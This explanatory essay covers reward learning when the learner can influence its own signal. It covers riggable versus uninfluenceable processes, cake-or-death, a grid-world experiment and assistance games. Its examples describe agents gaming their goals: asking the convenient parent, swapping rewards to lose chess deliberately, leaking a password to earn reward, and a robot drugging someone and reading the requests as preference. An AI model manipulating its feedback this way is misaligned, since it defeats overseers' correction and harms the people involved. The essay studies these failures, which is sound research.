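# Learning preferences from a source the learner can influence, and the gap between the signal and the intended target

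## A learner, a signal and what the signal is meant to report

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with machines that learn their goals from evidence about what people want. A video service infers its viewers' tastes from their clicks, a company trains its chatbot on users' ratings, and a household robot might ask its owner. The machine receives the click, the rating or the answer, and has to infer from it what the person wanted.

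Programmers usually start by writing the goal down, which sounds safer than having the machine learn it from people. In reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) improves by trial and error, the goal takes the form of a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each course of events. The agent tries to make that number large. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare writing a reward function to designing the scoring for a game. They describe how the designer tends to start with a simple rule that roughly fits the user's goals, then add a clause each time the agent finds an easy, unintended way to score well. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up can score well by emptying the bin onto the floor and picking the rubbish up again. If the machine instead learns its reward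 function from people who watch it work, they can at least mark down this trick when they see it.

A hotel robot controls the sound in a guest's room and must learn from a form whether the guest wants quiet or music. The ticked box is the signal, the evidence the robot receives about what it should aim for. The source is whatever produces the signal, which here is the guest but could also be a sensor or a grading program. The target is what the designers or users want the robot to aim for, whether or not any signal reflects it, which here is the evening this guest would actually like. A proxy is a quantity that someone optimises in place of the target and that can diverge from it, such as the number of guests who tick "satisfied" at checkout. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has seen so far. If the hotel chain trained a program to predict guests' judgements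 and used the predictions as the reward for training new robots, that program would be a reward model.

### Updating on evidence

The robot also needs a learning process, a rule that turns its history of actions and observations into probabilities over reward functions. The standard method is Bayesian updating, which starts with a probability for each reward function (the prior) and revises it according to how well that function predicted the evidence.

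Suppose that of every 100 guests 60 want quiet and 40 want music, and that people fill in forms carelessly. Of the 60 who want quiet, 48 tick "quiet" and 12 tick "music". Of the 40 who want music, 2 tick "quiet" and 38 tick "music". Before it reads the form, the robot gives quiet a probability of 0.6. A tick for "quiet" comes from 50 guests in all, 48 of whom mean it, so the tick raises the probability to 48/50, or 0.96. A tick for "music" lowers it to 12/50, or 0.24. Each tick is equally likely, and the average of the two later beliefs is

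0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.6,

which is where the robot started. This is no accident of the numbers. For any hypothesis h and any observation o that may or may not come,

P(h | o) · P(o) + P(h | not o) · P(not o) = P(h),

because the two terms on the left are just the two ways in which h can be true. The name for this is conservation of expected evidence: the average of one's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals one's present belief. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces the name to a blog post on the forum LessWrong and the idea to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whose reflection principle is roughly that anyone who knows what they will believe later should believe it now. A reasoner who obeys it can change their mind a great deal. They cannot expect to change it in a known direction.

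### The coin on the rock

A machine learning ordinary facts obeys this rule as long as it calculates correctly, but a machine learning its own goal may not, and the failure is easy to miss. *Learning and manipulating learning* (Armstrong, 2020) gives a very simple example. Someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. The agent must pursue one reward function if the coin is heads and another if it is tails. It starts with a 50–50 prior and updates on the last side it sees the coin showing.

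If the agent stays away from the coin, its probability of heads stays at 0.5. If it looks, it becomes certain of heads half the time and certain of tails half the time, so its probability of heads still averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. But if the agent sets the coin heads up and then looks, its probability of heads always goes from 0.5 to 1, and the agent has chosen its own goal.

The description "have a prior, then update on the evidence" fits both cases equally well, and the prior and the updating rule are the same in both. The problem is with the event the rule refers to, because "the coin shows heads when the agent last looks" has no fixed probability until the agent has decided how to act.

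### Two separate questions

Whether the learner's actions can change what it will learn is a separate question from whether what it learns matches the target. People tend to confuse the two, as if a machine that cannot tamper with its instructions must have understood them. In the hotel example, the guest may fill in the form at home before the trip, where the robot cannot influence the answers, or in the room with the robot standing there. In either case, the guest may think that "Would you like music this evening?" refers to the bar downstairs.

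| | The guest understands the question | The guest misreads the question |
|---|---|---|
| The guest fills in the form before arriving | The robot cannot sway the answer, and the answer fits what the guest wants. | The robot cannot sway the answer, and it plays music all night to someone who wanted to sleep. |
| The guest fills in the form with the robot in the room | The answer fits what the guest wants, provided the robot does nothing to push it. | The answer is wrong to begin with, and the robot can push it further off or put it right. |

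The top right corner deserves more attention than it gets. Armstrong (2018), in *Reward function learning*, imagines a domestic robot that can take instructions from an adult or from an infant who answers at random. A robot built to follow the infant learns a fact about its surroundings that it cannot influence. So does a robot that finds out what the adult wants and then does the opposite. The learning is sound in both cases, but the robots are useless or worse.

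His 2020 post makes the same point using the old riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A machine wants to know whether people prefer cake or death (a choice from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch). Suppose it asks a guard at random and takes the answer as the truth. This counts as proper learning because the machine cannot influence the answer, even though the answer is a lie half the time. Now suppose it first works out which guard is honest and only then asks. This second process is the one that goes wrong, although it sounds more careful. If the machine has nearly identified the honest guard, expects to hear "cake" and would find death easier to supply, it can leave before asking. It could also put pressure on the guard.

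A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a worse version of the top right corner, in which a machine's reward function is permanently fixed as the amount its human teacher smiles. The machine learns nothing, so it cannot influence what it learns, but it still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The objection seems right, and it limits what any cure for the coin problem can achieve. Preventing a machine from influencing its own goal does not guarantee that it will leave people alone if that goal is wrong.

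A process in the bottom row may still be acceptable. Most human feedback belongs there, because people answer differently depending on what a machine has done and how it asks, and Armstrong suggests that some steering may be worth accepting for the sake of other good qualities. A robot in the room can also explain that the question is about the bedroom. In the comments on the same post, he adds that when a machine asks people about their preferences, it learns something, the people learn something about themselves, and they form preferences they did not have before. He sees no clear line between manipulating someone and helping them make up their mind.

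### Learning while acting

So far the robot has been able to interfere but has had no particular reason to. It gains one when it learns and acts at the same time, which the literature calls learning online. Suppose it scores 3 for a successful evening of music and 1 for a successful evening of quiet, because quiet depends on the neighbours. If the robot is scored under whichever goal it ends up with, a tick for "music" is worth two points more than a tick for "quiet", so it has a reason to influence the guest's answer before the guest gives it. The feedback becomes one more thing to optimise, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, alongside the speakers and the volume.

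A learner can influence the signal by quite mild means. Armstrong's 2015 paper lists asking the question when the respondent is tired, phrasing it ambiguously, leading up to it with hypothetical cases, and choosing whom to ask. More extreme means include bribes, threats and seizing the channel that carries the answers. None of this requires malice or even a concept of deceit, because a search for high-scoring policies will find ones that lead to easy goals if such policies exist.

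If the learning finishes before the agent acts (offline learning), the agent has no reason to influence it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can only open the envelope and read it. If it is instead told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. They call a learning process that the agent can influence in this way "riggable".

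If designers do all the learning offline, they lose the chance to correct the goal when the agent finds an exploit that no one foresaw, which is what made learning attractive. Any misreading in the finished forms also remains. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers cannot have both full correction and full security. A company that trains a system, releases it and then trains the next round on users' reactions is still learning online, though slowly.

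A commenter on *Reward function learning* thought the separation was easier than this. If a program is trained on a fixed set of situations that a person has labelled with how good each one is, its output depends only on those labels. That is correct for a fixed set, but the commenter also wanted the machine to request the most informative labels. Armstrong objected that a machine that picks the questions can pick a series that leads the person towards a conclusion. The commenter replied that if a scoring system obeys conservation of expected evidence, its questions will not, by its own estimates, change the scores on average. Armstrong answered that this was the condition he wanted. They agreed on the requirement but disagreed about how hard it would be to build a machine that meets it.

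### Where the problem came from

The idea that machines should learn their goals this way owes much to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey argued that very intelligent agents trained to maximise reward would often pursue aims that conflict with people's, since reward is not what people want. As an alternative, he defined "value learners", agents that begin with an unknown utility function (here, a reward function) and an account of what counts as evidence about it. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains how such an agent should evaluate its plans, using the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The drone can find out which by accepting a small penalty. If it judges this plan by its present goal, which gives the two destinations equal weight, the information is worth nothing because both destinations are worth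 the same. To behave sensibly, the drone must judge the plan by the goal it will have once it knows where the customer is.

Armstrong posed this as a puzzle in his post *Cake, or death!* (2012), and the 2015 paper works through it again. A machine is split 50–50 between a goal that gives one point per cake and a goal that gives one point per death. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, without penalty, which goal is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its divided goal. If it asks, it will either make one cake or cause three deaths, with equal probability. A machine that scores those outcomes by its present, divided goal values them at 0.5 and 1.5, for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. This is the naive version of the problem, and the machine makes the same mistake as the drone. If it instead scores each outcome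 by the goal that the programmer's answer would establish, the outcomes are worth 1 and 3, for an average of 2, so it asks.

That repair fails once the machine can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmer would say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves the goal divided between cake and death and is still worth 1.5. The machine therefore doesn't ask, and causes three deaths despite having predicted the answer. If cake had been the easy option, it would have tried to get the question asked. Armstrong's remedy is to apply conservation of expected evidence to goals, so that no action or inaction may shift the expected probability that a given goal is the correct one.

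Even this condition is not quite enough, as another example in the 2015 paper shows. The machine can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and it learns which is easier to make before it acts. Without further advice, it makes the easy thing, for an expected value of 1.5. A reliable adviser would tell it that the hard thing is the right one. The machine would then make one of the hard thing, for a value of 1, so it avoids the adviser. Yet the probability that cake is right stays at exactly 0.5 whether or not the machine listens, because the set-up treats cake and death alike. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it must hold given any fact, including the fact that cake is hard to make.

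Armstrong had sorted the possibilities by what happens: the programmer says "cake", the programmer says "death", or nobody asks. A reader of the original post suggested sorting them instead by what the programmer would say if asked. A machine that has deduced the answer has then already learnt it, so it gains nothing by staying silent. This seems to resolve the puzzle, but only if there is a single answer that doesn't depend on how the machine asks. If two programmers disagree, the machine can again choose between answers.

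## A child who can choose which parent to ask

The main example in Armstrong and colleagues' 2020 paper is a family version of the two programmers who disagree. A child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor decides to ask a parent. Whichever parent the child asks first gives a definite answer, and the child adopts it permanently. It is easier to succeed in banking, so a child who ends up with the banker's reward function, R_B, scores 10, while one who ends up with the doctor's, R_D, scores 1.

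In the simplest version the child acts only once. It asks the mother (M) or the father (F) and hears "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), which allows four courses of events, or histories: MB, MD, FB and FD. R_B is worth 10 in all four and R_D is worth 1 in all four, so the only thing at stake is which reward function the child ends up with. The child's learning process, ρ, takes two lines:

P(R_B | MB, ρ) = P(R_B | FB, ρ) = 1

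P(R_D | MD, ρ) = P(R_D | FD, ρ) = 1

Whether this rule works like ordinary advice-taking depends on what the child believes about its parents before it asks. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the answer the father would give. The child's prior, ξ, assigns a probability to each environment.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

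A learning process is unriggable if the child expects to end up with the same reward function whatever it does. To make "expects" exact, Armstrong and colleagues take averages of reward functions. Half of R_B plus half of R_D is itself a reward function, which gives each history the average of the two scores. After a complete history h, the average is

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

and the process is unriggable for the prior ξ if the sum

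Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π, starting from any point h_m that the child may have reached. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to goals. Where it holds, one can ask halfway through what the child's goal currently is, because the answer doesn't depend on what the child does next. In a riggable process the question has no answer until the child has settled on a policy.

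Uninfluenceable is the stronger property. It requires a rule, η, that fixes how likely each reward function is to be the right one in each environment, without mentioning the child's actions. The child cannot see its environment directly and has to infer it from the history, so the condition is

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where μ runs over the environments. The child works out which world it is probably in, and the world determines the goal. Its actions affect how much it finds out, but they have no effect on what there is to find.

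Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. We can prove this by averaging the right-hand side of the last formula over all the histories that a policy π might produce. The factor P(R | η, μ) doesn't contain the history, so the averaging affects only the child's later beliefs about which world it is in. Those beliefs average to its present belief, so the result doesn't depend on π.

### Three sets of beliefs

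Suppose the child is sure that its parents agree but doesn't know on what, so it gives BB and DD a probability of 1/2 each. The rule η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD. If the mother says "banker", only BB remains possible, and the formula gives R_B with certainty, as ρ requires. The father's answer works in the same way. The process is uninfluenceable because the child can find out which of the two worlds it lives in by asking either parent.

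Now suppose the child thinks all four environments are equally likely. If it asks the mother, it ends up with R_B half the time and R_D the other half, for an average of ½R_B + ½R_D. If it asks the father, it gets the same average, so the process is unriggable, and worth 5.5 points either way.

However, no rule η can produce it. After the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and R_B is certain. The probabilities η gives R_B in those two worlds must therefore average 1, so both must be 1. After the father says "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and R_D is certain, so η must also give R_D probability 1 in BD, which is a contradiction. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines which career is right.

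Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". If it asks its mother, it gets R_B and 10 points, and if it asks its father, it gets R_D and 1 point. The process is riggable, and Armstrong and colleagues say it is not really learning, since the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
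|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree (BB or DD, equally likely) | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four environments are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

In general, the chance of hearing "banker" is P(BB) + P(BD) if the child asks the mother and P(BB) + P(DB) if the child asks the father, so the difference is P(BD) − P(DB). The process is unriggable exactly when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and uninfluenceable exactly when the parents cannot disagree.

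The balance in the second row is therefore easily upset. Suppose that before asking anyone, the child reads in the mother's diary that she favours banking. Only BB and BD remain possible, and they are equally likely. The mother will now certainly say "banker", while the father has an even chance of saying it, so asking her is worth 10 and asking him is worth 5.5. True information has given the child a reason to prefer one parent. If the parents always agreed, reading a diary would never create such a preference, because whatever the child learned about one parent's answer would also hold for the other's.

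Riggable processes need not involve people who disagree. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a post that Armstrong and colleagues cite, describes a bot that controls access to the secret parts of an internet forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, and it checks this by asking for a password. It therefore has a reason to tell users the password while nominally asking them for it. ("Wireheading" is the usual name for an agent seizing control of its own reward.)

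The researcher Ryan Carey suggested a compact way to think about the two properties, in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). He borrows the idea of a treatment effect from the statistics of trials. A drug's individual effect is the difference it makes to one patient, and its average effect is the mean over all of them. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, though no patient would call it inert. Carey's guess is that an uninfluenceable process is one where the data have no individual effect on the reward function, and that an unriggable process is one where they have no average effect. (He writes "riggability" for the second, but must mean its absence.)

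The guess fits the parents example well if the treatment is asking the mother instead of the father and the patients are the four environments. In BB and DD, the choice of parent makes no difference. In BD, asking the mother makes the child a banker instead of a doctor, and in DB it does the opposite. The average effect on the chance of becoming a banker is P(BD) − P(DB), the same difference as before. When all four environments are equally likely, the effects in BD and DB cancel.

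*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "uninfluenceable" in a different sense, for settings in which a person's reward function develops the same way under every policy as it would if the AI system did nothing. This sense describes the person, whereas the 2020 definition describes the learner. Two parents who never change their minds are uninfluenceable in the later sense, even if they disagree and the child asks whichever one will give the answer it wants.

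### A chess player that loses on purpose

A chess example in the same paper shows that the gap between the two properties is larger than the parent example suggests. The gap looks small in the parent example because a child that cannot improve its prospects by choosing a parent seems to have little room to misbehave.

A coin decides which side the agent plays. If it lands heads, the agent plays white and scores 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and scores 1 unless white wins. Before the toss, the agent may ask to swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. The process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of getting the function that rewards a win for white whether or not it asks for the swap.

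An agent that asks for the swap always plays one side but is rewarded when the other side wins. Losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent's best policy is to ask for the swap and lose deliberately, which is the opposite of what the designers meant to teach it.

To see how this gets past the condition, look at what the agent maximises. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

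in which each reward function scores the same history that led to it. Unriggability fixes the average reward function, which is half one function and half the other with or without the swap. It puts no constraint on which function goes with which game, and the swap pairs each one with the wrong colour. In Carey's terms, the swap has a large effect on a game that follows heads and an equal and opposite effect on a game that follows tails.

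### When the two properties coincide

One of the paper's theorems is surprising given the chess player. Every unriggable process has an equivalent uninfluenceable one, provided we may enlarge the set of environments. The two are equivalent in that they assign the same probabilities to observations and give the same average reward function after every history. Every policy therefore has the same value under both, so the best policy is the same too.

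For the child who thinks all four environments equally likely, the construction assigns these reward functions:

- in BB, 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D
- in BD and in DB, 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D
- in DD, 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B

If the mother says "banker", the child is in BB or BD with equal probability, and the average of the two functions is

½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B,

as it should be. In points, BB is worth 14.5, the two mixed environments 5.5 and DD −3.5. The answer "banker" is then worth (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10 and the answer "doctor" (5.5 − 3.5)/2 = 1.

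The sums are right, but this is a peculiar account of a child learning what it should do. Plain R_B is not the correct goal in any environment. Where both parents would say "banker", the correct goal is 1.5 times R_B minus half of R_D, the doctor's function. The assignment is also not unique. Armstrong and colleagues point out that 2R_B in BB, 2R_D in DD and zero in the mixed environments works equally well, but this would make a child with divided parents indifferent to everything. The construction works because a policy's value depends only on averages. The certainty of R_B is interchangeable with an even chance of two odd functions that average to R_B, just as a certain 10 points is worth the same as an even chance of 14.5 or 5.5.

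Averaging over the existing environments doesn't always work. Suppose the parents write down their answers, and the child chooses whose answer to follow and then sees both notes. It then knows which environment it is in, so there is no other environment to average with. If it is in BD, the correct reward function would have to be R_B if it chose the mother and R_D if it chose the father. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by adding twelve "impossible" environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. With the four ordinary environments, this makes sixteen, each with probability 1/16. The impossible environments compensate for one another, so the child still predicts the notes correctly. If it chooses the father and sees that both parents wrote "banker", four environments fit, and their reward functions average to R_B.

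The same method works for the chess player, using coins that land one way if the agent asks for the swap and the other way if it doesn't. Once the prior includes such coins, the process counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent still deliberately loses its games because the equivalence preserves the best policy. The theorem is therefore less reassuring than it seems, since an uninfluenceable process protects against such behavior only if the environments in its prior could exist.

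A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a more general version of this worry. If the goal is plainly open to influence, a prior that treats it as fixed must rest on strange assumptions about the world, and those could lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour. The commenter had looked for a toy example of this and hadn't found a good one, but the chess player and its coins seem to be one. The commenter also thought Armstrong and colleagues should have looked first for constraints on the actual environment, and turned to the learner's prior only where those were missing.

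### Losing under every reward function

Riggable processes have a worse fault. Suppose the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" loses 1 point for asking its mother, whichever reward function it ends up with.

| | Score under R_B | Score under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| The child asks the mother | 9 | 0 |
| The child asks the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by one point in both columns. But the child will have R_B if it asks its mother and R_D if it asks its father, so it compares 9 in one column with 1 in the other and asks its mother despite the one-point penalty. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because the agent follows a policy even though another is sure to do better under every reward function it might learn.

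They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows its best policy. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions in a way that respects weighted averages, and the histories that led to each function now lead to its replacement. Taking a point off for asking the mother is one such relabelling. Before that deduction, the child chose 10 over 1 and gave up nothing under either function.

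If a process is riggable, there is a last moment at which two actions lead to different average reward functions. The proof chooses new functions that all score one point less after the first action than after the second, with the first action leading to a function that scores well. For the child, R_B could be worth 1 after asking the mother and 2 after asking the father, while R_D is worth −1 and 0. The child asks its mother, because that leads to R_B and a score of 1, while asking its father would lead to R_D and a score of 0. Under either function, it would have scored one point more by asking its father.

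The theorem guarantees that some set of reward functions will cause the problem, but not that the designers' own set will. A company with a riggable process might be lucky in its reward functions and never see its agent give up points. But it could not safely reuse the process for other goals, or detect the fault from the agent's behaviour alone. Armstrong and colleagues note that if you score each history by the reward functions learnt in it, you can't tell from the resulting overall reward function whether the learning process was riggable. A child that gives up points to ask its mother behaves just like a child that learns nothing and has a fixed preference for asking her.

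### The experiment on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also turned the example into a small program. The agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high. It starts in the middle row, with the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Some money, worth 10 under R_B, is directly north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, is directly south. Every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both functions. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its reward function. Unlike the child in the simple version, it can also choose not to ask, in which case it stays split 50–50 between the two functions.

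They trained the agent by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. A state combined one of the twelve squares with one of three beliefs: certainly banker, certainly doctor or undecided. For comparison, they also trained a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked over and asked her. They measured both agents' true performance against the mother's answer and ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

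In the first set-up, the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The counterfactual agent treats this as settled and steps straight north, scoring 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent walks to the mother, hears an answer it could have predicted, walks back and then goes north, which takes five turns and scores 9.5. The trip is pointless under either reward function, but the standard agent can become certain of R_B only by asking. Without that certainty, it would score the money at half its value.

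If both parents will say "doctor", the results are worse. The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. The standard agent could score 0.7 by asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope. Instead it asks nobody, stays undecided and takes the money, which it values at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's function, the correct one, it scores −0.1. Because the parents agree, the agent gains nothing by choosing between them, and the process is riggable only because the agent can refuse to ask.

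When all four environments are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father, because he is nearer. It scores 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", for an average of 5.2 by its own count. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0. Measured by the mother's answer, however, the standard agent pursues the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree, which is half the time, and scores −0.3 on those occasions. Its true average is

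¼ × 9.7 + ¼ × 0.7 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own count | Its score by the mother's answer | The counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
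| The same answer, either one equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the last row, where the process is uninfluenceable, the two agents behave identically.

The third row depends on Armstrong and colleagues' decision, made before any training, that the mother is right. If the father were right, the standard agent would truly earn its 5.2, and the counterfactual agent, still deferring to the mother, would average 2.25. The refusal to ask is stronger evidence of a fault, because the agent ignores both parents even though they agree. But each of these scores can be calculated from the definitions. The experiment confirms that an ordinary training method finds the manipulative policies without being shown them, at least on twelve squares, but it doesn't show how often larger systems would find them.

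### What the mother would have said

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues explain it by adding a third instruction to their envelope example, which is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still scribble in the envelope, but it learns nothing from its own scribbles about what would otherwise have been there.

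To apply this to any learning process ρ, the designer picks a default policy π, such as staying switched off or walking to the mother. For each environment, one then works out what ρ would have concluded if the agent had followed the default:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The result depends on the environment and the chosen default, not on the agent's actual behaviour, so it serves as the rule η in the definition of an uninfluenceable process. If the child's default is to ask its mother, R_B is the right function in BD and R_D in DB. A child that asks its father anyway learns what he thinks but, if all four environments were equally likely, nothing about its own goal. *Learning and manipulating learning* compares this to the riddle of the two guards, with the machine following what the honest guard would have answered had it asked immediately.

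What the child learns depends heavily on the default. If the child's default were to toss a coin to decide which parent to ask, the formula would give R_B and R_D equal probability in BD, and a child that discovered its parents disagreed would stay undecided forever. Someone has to decide whose answer counts and when, and if they decide badly, an uninfluenceable learner will pursue a proxy.

A purely algebraic repair can also make a process unriggable, by adding a correction to the reward functions after each action. Suppose the mother is sure to say "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. The correction must make the father's average equal R_B. After he says "banker", the child's reward function becomes 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, and after he says "doctor" it becomes 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D. The child no longer gains by choosing which parent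 to ask, since asking either is worth 10 points on average. But it can no longer learn from its father that it should simply be a doctor, and it may end up with a goal that neither parent proposed.

The counterfactual remedy avoids these odd mixtures, but the designers must specify the default policy in advance, and the agent needs a model of the world good enough to work out what would have happened under that policy. As Armstrong and colleagues observe, even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", and defining them is itself an unsolved problem.

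The remedy also restricts later correction. Suppose the mother watches the child study for a year and changes her mind. Under the counterfactual rule, her new opinion counts only as evidence of what she would have said on the default path, and it may not be evidence even of that if she changed her mind because of something she saw the child do. If the designers want this change of mind to count, the child's goal will depend on what she sees, and the child will have a reason to manage what she sees. This is why a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certain to be riggable. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be "almost unriggable" and still be easy to specify and correct.

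## A robot that updates correctly on a wrong model of the human

A robot that has no influence over what it learns still needs a model of the human to interpret what people say and do. This model is an assumption about how a person's words and actions depend on what the person wants. The child choosing between banking and medicine used a very crude model, which was that whatever the parent says is right. If the model is wrong, the robot can apply the rules of probability correctly and still become confident of something false.

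### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game in which most of this argument takes place. It addresses two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program watches someone act and infers which reward function that person is maximising. The first is that the robot may adopt that reward as its own, so a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee itself. The paper instead gives the robot one permanent objective, which is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if no robot were there. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A better one would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask about the button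 with the steam symbol.

Their game, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human H and a robot R. A random draw fixes the starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities behind the draw, but only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state s and choose actions, and both receive the same reward,

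R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

The parameter θ stays fixed during the game. Because the payoff is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, though neither behavior is written into the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible with policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects the human to act this way concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90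 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.04 on the first move but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

In general, two paperclips lead to a total of 92θ and one of each leads to 51, so a person who is teaching should make two paperclips only if θ exceeds 51/92, or about 0.55. A robot that knows the person is teaching therefore draws a different conclusion from two paperclips than a robot that doesn't. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the robot's new belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it has just seen. The robot has to know what the person would have done if they had wanted something else in order to interpret what they did.

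### Why the best player does not rig the game

Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that choosing a prior over what people want is the easy part, and that almost the whole problem lies in the rule for updating it, which he calls a bridging law. In a typical assistance game, the law is that the human knows θ and is noisily rational, meaning they usually pick the better action and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Armstrong thought this law would permit a robot to drug someone with heroin, because the drugged person would ask for more and the law treats a request as evidence of a desire. He adds that brain surgery also becomes a valid option if the law doesn't define who counts as "the human".

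Rohin Shah, who was then writing a paper on assistance games, objected in the comments that this depends on the robot's design. In one design he described, an estimator uses a fixed rule to convert the person's behaviour into beliefs about their reward, and a separate actor with an accurate model of the world tries to score well by the estimator's final beliefs. Shah agreed that this actor would rig the estimator. In the other design, a single agent follows the best policy for the assistance game as a whole, valuing each plan by its expected reward under the prior.

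That agent has no reason to rig the learning process. The draw fixed θ before the robot acted, so the robot's beliefs about θ obey conservation of expected evidence under every policy. In the terms used for the child and its parents, the process is uninfluenceable and therefore unriggable.

Shah did not claim that this robot would behave well in the real world. If people are not noisily rational, the robot may give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, treat their request for more as evidence that they do, and keep supplying it. This would be a terrible mistake, but the robot would have made it while trying to learn what the person wants, not in order to give itself an easier goal.

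### An answer after a dose

A example with hypothetical numbers, which come from neither writer, illustrates the difference. A robot looks after a person and assigns a probability of 0.5 to that person wanting a certain drug. It assumes that, when asked, someone who wants the drug says "yes" with probability 0.9 and someone who doesn't want it says "yes" with probability 0.1. These probabilities are accurate for people who have never taken the drug, but after one dose, 95% of people say "yes", whether or not they wanted it beforehand.

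The robot gives a dose and then asks. By its own model, it will hear "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, which would move its belief to 0.9 or to 0.1. It expects an average of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

What happens is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

Each of the robot's updates follows Bayes' rule, but across a thousand such robots, the average belief would climb from 0.5 to 0.86 because of answers that contain no information. A robot with a correct model of dosed answers puts the probability of "yes" at 0.95 in both cases, so its belief stays at 0.5 after either answer.

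A robot with a wrong model of the human therefore satisfies conservation of expected evidence under its own probabilities, which are the ones Shah's argument concerns, but not under the real ones.

Suppose the robot understands how a dose changes people's answers but keeps its old rule for updating. Suppose also that a steady supply of the drug is worth 3 to someone who wants it, being left alone is worth 1 to someone who doesn't, and the wrong choice is worth 0. If the robot asks before giving any dose, it supplies the drug after a "yes", for an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and leaves the person alone after a "no", for 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The average is 1.8.

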